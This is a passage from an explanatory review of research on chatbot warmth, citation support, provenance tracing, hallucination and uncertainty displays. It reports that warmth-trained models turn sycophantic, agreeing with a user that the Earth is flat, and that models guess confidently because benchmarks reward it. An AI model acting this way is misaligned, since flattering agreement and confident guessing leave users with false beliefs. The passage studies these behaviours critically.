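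The choice of words had little or no effect. A separate group did change their views after reading articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI, so the questions could detect a change. The result is some evidence against the fear that words such as "hallucination" mislead people as soon as they read them, although years of exposure could still matter. We can conclude little about chatbots from it, because the study varied how writers describe AI rather than how AI addresses its users, and the survey didn't ask whether people would believe a chatbot's answer.

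### Warmer models, more mistakes

All these experiments looked for an effect on people. Ibrahim and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, looked for an effect on the model's answers:

1. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies.
2. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same.
3. They trained five models on the rewritten replies. These were GPT-4o itself and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.
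4. They put the same questions to the original and warm versions of each model and counted the wrong answers.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions did worse on all four tests.

| Type of question | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
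| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for plain questions. The gap grew when users revealed more about themselves, reaching 11.9 points when they expressed sadness along with the question and 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a more dangerous example. Most models will dismiss as a hoax the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

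Any retraining can damage a model, so the team tested whether warmth caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Using the system prompt to ask a model to be warm, without retraining, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

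The most important comparison is with the cold models, and its result held when the researchers extended it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained only two cold models for the original version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They added GPT-4o for the version published in Nature in April 2026. The cold models still made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, though the share of comparisons that were statistically significant fell from about 90% to 79%. The title also became more cautious, changing from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy".

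It is still unclear what the models learned. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, so they may have missed cases where GPT-4o softened a correction while making it friendlier. The models could have learned from such cases to challenge false beliefs less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, because warmth and frankness often conflict in human writing, a model trained to sound warm may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Better rewriting would solve the first problem but not the second.

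The size of the effect in current chatbots is also uncertain. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and the leading companies may use more sophisticated training than a few thousand rewritten replies. But companies that build companion or counselling apps often adapt existing models much as the experiment did. The problem has also appeared in a major product. OpenAI withdrew a change to GPT-4o's personality over concerns that it had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users.

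Warmth training can leave users with more false beliefs even if they don't trust the chatbot more. The share of questions that leave a user believing a falsehood is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers the user accepts. If a user accepts 80% of wrong answers, a model with a 20% error rate leaves them with 16 false beliefs for every 100 questions. If warmth training raises the error rate to 27%, the number rises to about 22. A survey would show no change in trust, because the user still accepts wrong answers at the same rate.

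A warm model is especially likely to make errors when the user already holds a false belief. Few people check an answer that confirms what they think, so users may be more likely to accept these extra errors than other ones. Even if the trust game result applied to factual questions, it wouldn't show that a warm manner is safe.

### Making a chatbot sound like a machine

Cheng and colleagues drew on earlier research and rewrites by their 350 participants to collect many proposals for making chatbots sound less human. These include dropping "I", stating that the system isn't human, avoiding verbs such as "think" and "know", and leaving out friendly remarks. Some of the proposals conflict. For example, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" makes clear that the system isn't human but uses "I". One phrase can also create several impressions, as when "I'm sorry" suggests an emotion, concern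 for the user and a sense of self. Only five of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) turns similar ideas into seven rules for programming assistants. The rules ban the first person, expressions of feeling, hedging, stated preferences, references to earlier remarks, conversational phrasing and pleasantries. "Unfortunately, the test fails" becomes "The test fails." Miller argues that a message such as "I've fixed the bug" implies that someone has checked the result, while "Applied patch to line 42" invites the programmer to check it.

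Miller tested the rules on Claude Sonnet 4 in 780 conversations about 30 programming tasks, using them as a system prompt in half of the conversations. The number of human-like expressions fell from 1,233 without the rules to 33 with them. The answers were also 49% shorter, but that accounts for little of the drop, since the rate fell from about 6 per thousand words to 0.3. Makers could therefore easily change how often a chatbot uses such expressions, without retraining the model.

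It is less clear what users would lose. Miller didn't test whether the shorter answers were as good, so they may have lost explanations and warnings along with the chat. The experiment also didn't involve any users, so it couldn't show whether people check machine-like answers more carefully, which Miller considers the most pressing question. The rules also suit programming better than some other uses, since few people want sympathy from a programming tool.

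The ban on hedging needs care in a tool for looking things up. Miller's version replaces "it seems like it might be" with "unverified", which keeps the warning. But some of Cheng's participants thought "maybe", and even "Confidence: 100%", made a system sound human. Removing everything that sounds human would therefore also remove the signs that an answer might be wrong.

Machine-like wording could also mislead people, because some users already expect chatbots to work like databases. Suppose a model gives the wrong opening year for the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge. "I think it opened in 1950" sounds like a person trying to remember, while "Opening year: 1950" looks like an entry in an engineering database. The second wording would replace the false idea that the model works like a person with the false idea that it works like a database, and people might accept the wrong year more readily.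 Researchers could test this by planting wrong answers in both styles and counting how many people accept them.

Developers may be able to avoid the errors the Oxford study found without making models less warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. A chatbot trained this way might console someone who feels down and still tell them that the Earth is round. The researchers don't yet know whether either method would preserve both qualities.

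## Do the sources shown with an answer support it?

The links in a chatbot's answer or an AI Overview should show where a statement comes from, called its provenance, so that a reader can check it. A reader who follows a link can ask whether the page is a good source, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, as four possible replies about the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge show.

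| Answer | Page behind the link | Good source? | Supports the claim? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1940 | The state's official history of the bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1940 | The state's page about bridge tolls | Yes | No | Yes |
| It opened in 1950 | A travel blog that confuses the two bridges | No | Yes | No |
| It opened in 1950 | The state's official history, which gives 1940 | Yes | No | No |

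A claim is supported if the cited page backs it up, even if the page is wrong. If a blog gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, an answer that repeats the date and cites the blog is still supported. Most citation audits measure support because a program can compare an answer with a page without knowing the correct date.

### Where a cited answer can fail

Retrieval can go wrong at several points, and so can the further step of attaching links to the answer:

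1. The search fetches the wrong page, such as one about the 1950 bridge.
2. The model misreads the right page and takes the wrong year from it.
3. The model adds a claim that none of the pages contains, such as the name of the designer. It may have learned this in training, and it may be correct.
4. The system attaches a link to the wrong claim, so that a page about the collapse appears beside a sentence about the cost.

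A wrong page is probably the hardest of these to catch by following the link, because 1950 does appear on the page and the reader has to notice that the page is about another bridge.

### An audit of 98,020 claims

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports how often this process fails. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the team at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in the United States. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Every overview cited at least one page, with a median of eight.

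The team saved the text of the cited pages and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single facts. The model then compared each fact with all the pages the overview cited and gave the fact one of five labels.

| Label | Example from the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, and a page says so | 84.6% |
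| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m., but the pages give that time only for 2025 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024, but one page says 2023 and another 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page says it will only loop around it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS, which no page mentions | 7.0% |

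The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that the audit counts as unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or disagreed with each other about it. The text the team retrieved did not address the other 7.0%.

The labels look dependable. Two people rechecked 100 of them, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with only two, both too generous. The model was less reliable at splitting the answers into facts. It missed about one fact in six, so the audit doesn't show how well the pages supported those.

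The 11.0% figure is probably too high because the team didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which made up 14.2% of the links. If such a page supported every omitted claim in the overviews that cited one, the unsupported share would drop to about 6.7%. Incorrect claims would still count as unsupported even if one of these pages supported them, because a claim that one cited page supports and another contradicts is ambiguous under the audit's rules, and ambiguous claims count as unsupported.

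Weather caused the other distortion. Only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported, mostly because overviews took temperatures from Google's live data, and the forecast had changed by the time the team's program saved the cited page, often hours or days later. Many of these claims were presumably true when Google displayed them, but a user who followed the link the next day couldn't have confirmed them either.

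### From claims to whole answers

An error rate of 11% per claim compounds when an answer contains many claims. If errors are independent, an answer with eight claims has a 39% chance (0.89⁸) of being fully supported. The average overview had 12.9 claims, which would lower that chance to 22%.

Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, nearly twice the expected share. This is partly because overviews vary in length, and short ones contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. Errors also cluster, which leaves more overviews with none. If the system fetches a page about the wrong bridge, for example, it may get the opening year, length and cost all wrong. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported. Because errors cluster, a user who finds one unsupported claim has good reason to doubt the rest of that answer.

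The team measured source quality with an existing score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of a website's credibility. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for everything on the first page of search results. However, the top three results, which get most of the attention, scored slightly higher than the overviews (0.753 against 0.736). Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page.

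Yet source quality and support were largely unrelated. The quality score describes the publisher, while support depends on what the model did with the page, so a model can accurately repeat a careless blog or misread a Reuters article. The score also applies to whole websites rather than individual pages, and about 40% of the cited links had no score. Citing better sites should still make answers more accurate, but it won't stop a model from adding claims that the sites don't make.

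### The same product, asked about health

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for the same product. In September 2026, the team at Northwestern University asked Google 3,611 health questions, and an overview appeared for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations compiled by OpenAI. For each one, physicians had listed what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid.

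The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check only about half of them against a cited page.

| Type of statement | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| Cited, and judged supported | 23.8% |
| Cited, and judged unsupported | 26.8% |
| Factual, but with no citation | 20.8% |
| Impossible to settle because a cited page was unreadable | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational remarks | 17.8% |

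A program called HallOumi classified 47.1% of the cited statements it could check as supported by their sources. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped her head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

HallOumi passed fewer statements than people did, so the team corrected for its mistakes. People judged 100 of the same statements and found 67 supported. HallOumi had passed 51 of those 67 and 3 of the other 33. If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should pass (51/67)p + (3/33)(1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to the 47.1% it passed gives p = 56.7%. The correction rests on only 100 statements, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

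About 9% of the overviews cited no sources. This was more common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). Unusually long questions partly explain both results, since among shorter questions 5.8% of overviews had no citations and the link with risk was weaker.

### Why the audits disagree

The unsupported share was 11% in one audit and about 43% in the other. Health can't explain the gap, because 94.8% of health claims in the Washington study were supported, the highest share of any category. That study used trending searches, half of them about sport, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation, so an overview had to combine several pages or go beyond them. Support in the Northwestern study also fell from 52% to 46% as questions became more complex.

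The methods differed at least as much as the questions. Grok compared each claim with every page that the overview cited, so the Washington audit couldn't detect a link attached to the wrong claim. HallOumi checked each statement against the pages cited for it. It also judged longer units, which are less likely to be fully supported. If a sentence contains two independent facts, each with an 89% chance of support, both will be supported only 79% of the time.

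The choice of checking program probably matters too. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier test in which Oumi, HallOumi's maker, used HallOumi to check overviews. It rated 67% of statements as supported. The unsupported share was three times as high as in the check with Grok, though the questions were again different.

Pages that the researchers couldn't read affected the two studies' figures in opposite ways. The Washington audit counted a claim as unsupported if it appeared only on an unread social media page, which made Google look worse. The Northwestern team excluded a statement if one of its pages was unreadable and the others didn't support it, but counted it as supported if another page did. This made Google look better. Unread pages therefore can't explain the gap between the two studies, and reading them all would probably widen it.

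The Washington figure is the better guide for an ordinary news search, but someone who types in a long description of their symptoms should expect a rate closer to the Northwestern figure. Neither figure measures how often answers are false.

### Supported and still wrong

The Northwestern team measured accuracy separately, by having GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' lists. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. In 2,065 cases the physicians named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those cases contained one. One such claim was that a patient should have blood levels checked every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days.

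Overviews that were better supported by their citations scored no higher on these lists (correlation 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest three explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus, in which case copying them faithfully won't help. The model may be answering mainly from its parameters. Or the system may write the answer before it looks for pages that seem to match. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, but if it is either of the last two, the links are a poor guide to where the answer came from.

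The scoring could explain part of the result more simply. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for something missing and 11% for something wrong. A citation audit checks only the statements in an answer, so it can't detect a missing warning. HallOumi's mistakes would also hide any weak relationship. The finding is good evidence that a well-cited overview isn't necessarily a good medical answer, but weaker evidence that citations are unrelated to truth.

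### Tests on news

Broken and invented links were a serious problem in early 2025. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Over 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

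Grok 3 gave 200 citations, and 154 of them led to error pages. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

The test was harsh in some ways. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, though a tool could still have reported that it hadn't found the article. The researchers asked each question only once. They also tested whether a tool could find the page a text came from, not whether a cited page supports an answer. The products have changed since, and invented web addresses now seem much rarer, at least in AI Overviews, where the Washington team got text from more than 99% of the pages it tried to collect.

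A larger test followed in June and July 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, according to the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the test. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reported that almost half of the answers had a significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%, so at least 11% had serious sourcing problems without major accuracy problems. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

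Two reports from late summer 2026 again show why source quality and truth need separate tests. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). That is encouraging about the truth of chatbots' answers, but a few weeks later the press freedom group RSF found that chatbots were passing on content from Russian state outlets under sanctions (Euronews, 2026, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*). A citation to such an outlet may still support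 the claim beside it.

### What links do to readers

Links could still be useful if readers noticed when they were bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether they do with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some saw the answers without links. Others saw them with links, which were sometimes valid and sometimes broken, irrelevant or invented. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answers were.

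Invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. References also made people more willing to share the answer with a friend. The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for those outside the technology industry. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI.

Another part of the experiment suggests that people respond to almost any sign of approval. The researchers showed what percentage of users had supposedly found each answer helpful, but they had picked the number at random. Participants trusted answers with high percentages more than answers with low ones.

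The experiment measured stated trust in answers to mostly political questions, and participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. Each answer stayed the same whichever links came with it, so the experiment doesn't show that bad links make people believe falsehoods. Kim and colleagues (2025) deliberately included wrong answers and found that sources helped people reject them. Both results could hold if people sometimes learn from a real page that an answer is wrong, but don't notice a bad link unless they open it.

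Few people seem to check the sources. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but not enough to tell good links from bad. Outside the laboratory, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Checking is also tedious. To check an overview with 13 claims and eight links, a reader has to search several long pages for sentences that may not be there.

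### Showing the exact passage

The simplest way to reduce this work is to take the reader straight to the relevant sentence. Google's overviews partly do this. Their links contain a few words from the cited passage, so a browser can scroll to those words and highlight them. Other systems quote the passage beside the answer. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, which rules out an invented quotation.

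Even an exact quotation may mislead. "The bridge opened in 1950" could come from an accurate page about a replacement bridge when the answer is about the original. Readers need enough of the surrounding text to see which bridge the sentence refers to. They also can't tell what else is on the page from a passage chosen to support the answer.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tried to show both. Their system answers questions about a set of research papers:

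1. In advance, a language model splits every paper into single claims, and a program finds the sentences that give evidence for each.
2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into claims.
3. A model matches the claims in the answer with relevant claims in the papers.
4. The screen lists the papers' claims with their evidence, in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it leaves them out.

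The red list is the most valuable part because ordinary citations don't show what an answer left out. A similar display for answers about medicines could show omitted warnings beside the answer. But the list's accuracy depends on the model that compiles it. In tests on two existing collections of scientific claims, PaperTrail's method found 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other.

The researchers compared PaperTrail with a simpler display that showed the exact source passage when a user clicked on a sentence. The 26 participants worked in research roles at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with each display, and could question a chatbot about the four papers behind the drafts.

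| | Exact passage | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered usability and participants' trust in the model. The other differences could easily be due to chance, and participants kept just as much of the model's text. Many blamed this on the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, which was a handicap because an answer took around 90 seconds to arrive. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

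Martin-Boyle and colleagues may be right that there is a gap between what people think of a model and what they do with its output, but their measure of reliance can't establish it. The score is 1 minus the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer text, so someone who replaces 50 words of a 200-word draft gets 0.75. Someone who checks every sentence, finds no mistakes and changes nothing gets 1, the same as someone who never looked. PaperTrail also marked the claims in the chatbot's answers, not those in the draft, so participants had to apply what they learned about the answers to the draft themselves. A better test would plant known errors in the draft and count how many of them participants corrected.

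### Tracing an answer to its training text

These designs need a set of documents to compare the answer with. When a model answers from its parameters, the only such set is its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches this data for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

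After the model has written an answer, OLMoTrace looks for passages in it that also appear word for word in the training data. Scanning trillions of tokens each time would take too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The tool can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

Most short phrases appear somewhere in so much text, so the tool has to pick out the interesting matches. It multiplies the frequencies of a passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it would keep 23 passages. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they fit the question and answer. The process takes about 4.5 seconds.

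In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the words and showed documents that contained them, often with the address of the original web page. A user could then judge whether the page was reliable and what the words meant in context.

A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the date from thousands of other pages that worded it differently, and it might have written the same sentence without the matching page. To establish a cause, researchers would have to estimate how the answer would change without that document, and the usual methods for this require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes or citations. A page containing the words "the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950" might go on to call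 this a common mistake.

The lack of a match also proves little, since a small change of wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up a passage that would otherwise have matched. On longer passages, this left the tool with short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. The same problem occurs in ordinary prose, because models usually reword the facts they have learned.

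## Does showing a model's uncertainty help its users?

Checking sources takes time, and readers rarely know which answers are worth checking. A chatbot could help by marking the answers most likely to be wrong. This works only if most of the marked answers are wrong and readers then doubt those answers more than others. But chatbots often state guesses as firmly as facts, partly because of how developers test them.

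### Why models guess

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute such guesses to how models learn and how developers grade their answers.

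Guessing begins in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict human text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once in a sample, many others are probably missing from it, so the share that appears once is an estimate of how much is missing. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies that also suggest that the rarer a subject is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make things up about it.

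The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could teach a language model to say "I don't know" too, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

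Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is higher than the 0 for "I don't know" only when p is above 75%.

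| Chance of being right | Expected points, usual marking | Expected points, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Changing the marking scheme can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table below applies the penalty of 3 to the summary's figures.

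| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, usual marking | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

Under the usual marking, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, both models would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. But they weren't told about a penalty, and they might have answered fewer questions if they had been.

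The argument shows that a developer chasing high scores has a reason to encourage guessing, but it doesn't measure how much guessing the tests cause. Guessing may also have other causes. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, which new marking schemes for tests would not change. Getting a model to follow a stated threshold is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which models failed to learn different behaviour for different thresholds, and proposes a new training method meant to fix this.

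### How often the leading models guess now

Some tests do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that in November 2025 even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

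Scores have since risen a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It scores 67 and gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

The published "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 this is 12 out of 21, or about 57%, so when the model lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines to answer. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong, which is about one in eight.

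Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, but they also answer less. Versions of Fable 5.2 take the top three places with scores of 64 and above, so Carbon can't have scored more than 64. Given its 4% rate, Carbon therefore got at most about 65% of the questions right and gave a partial answer or none to a third or more. If it got more than about half of the questions right, it would still beat Fable 5.2 under a penalty of 3.

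A low rate can also be a sign of ignorance. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, comes next at 8%, and Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate of all, 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B on an earlier version of the test. Such models presumably decline most questions. OpenAI points out that a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas a model that has learned some must work out whether it has learned enough to answer.

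A model that knows more isn't always more cautious. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The shares of right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the two models' scores were level. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the older model would score higher.

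These are hard questions that test recall, and people ask chatbots many easier ones. But even the best model will regularly get specialised questions wrong, and its users need something in the answers to tell which are wrong.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

To be useful, a confidence figure must be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training but less so after later training.

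Discrimination means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that gets 60% of questions right and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but those scores can't help users tell which answers are wrong.

Developers can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities that a model gives to its tokens. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses their average, c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)/T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the average can hide doubt about the word that matters most. Suppose the four words of "It opened in 1950" have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 99% and 40%. The average is a high 81%, even though the model gives the year only 40%. Token probabilities can still help predict errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*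 (2026) found that GPT-4o's rescaled probabilities predicted both its mistakes and when it would decline to answer. They predicted its refusals about ten times as strongly as measures such as the difficulty of the question.

A developer or user can also ask any chatbot how confident it is. The reply is generated text like any other, though, and Barkan and colleagues found that models tend to be overconfident. Training can improve these confidence estimates by rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

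Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. They may agree in substance but differ in wording, so Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, group the answers by meaning before measuring the disagreement. The result is called semantic entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose we ask a model ten times when the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened. Answers that mean the same thing, such as "It opened in 1940" and "The year was 1940", go into the same group. In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

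| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say 1940 | 0 |
| Six say 1940, three say 1950, one says 1938 | 1.30 |
| Ten different years | 3.32 |
| All say 1950 | 0 |

In the second row, the sum is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30. Without the grouping, ten answers that all gave 1940 in different words would score 3.32, the same as ten answers that each gave a different year.

Semantic entropy requires generating several answers to each question, which costs more and takes longer. It also raises false alarms when a question has several good answers. If someone asks about "the Tacoma bridge" and half the answers give the year the original opened while half give the year its replacement opened, the answers disagree because the question is ambiguous.

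The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. But a model that has learned a mistake from its training text will repeat it. If that text included many travel blogs that confuse the two bridges, the model may say 1950 all ten times, give "1950" a high token probability and report 95% confidence. All these figures measure how strongly the model favors an answer, so they can't distinguish a learned mistake from knowledge. They also don't show what an answer has left out.

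### Trusting less or judging better

Even a good estimate of a model's uncertainty helps users only if it improves what they do with an answer, and making them more suspicious isn't enough. Suppose a model gets 90 questions in 100 right, and its users accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Someone then adds a warning to every answer, and both shares fall by 20 percentage points. Users now reject 18 more right answers and only 2 more wrong ones. The warning is worthwhile only if believing a falsehood does more than nine times as much harm as missing a truth. As models improve, users would reject even more right answers for each wrong one they avoid. A good display would make users reject more wrong answers without rejecting nearly as many more right ones.

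Highlighting a model's confidence or uncertainty has often failed to help users judge which answers to trust. In Li and Aral's search experiment, highlighting the model's confidence lowered trust whether it was high or low. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the correct answers.

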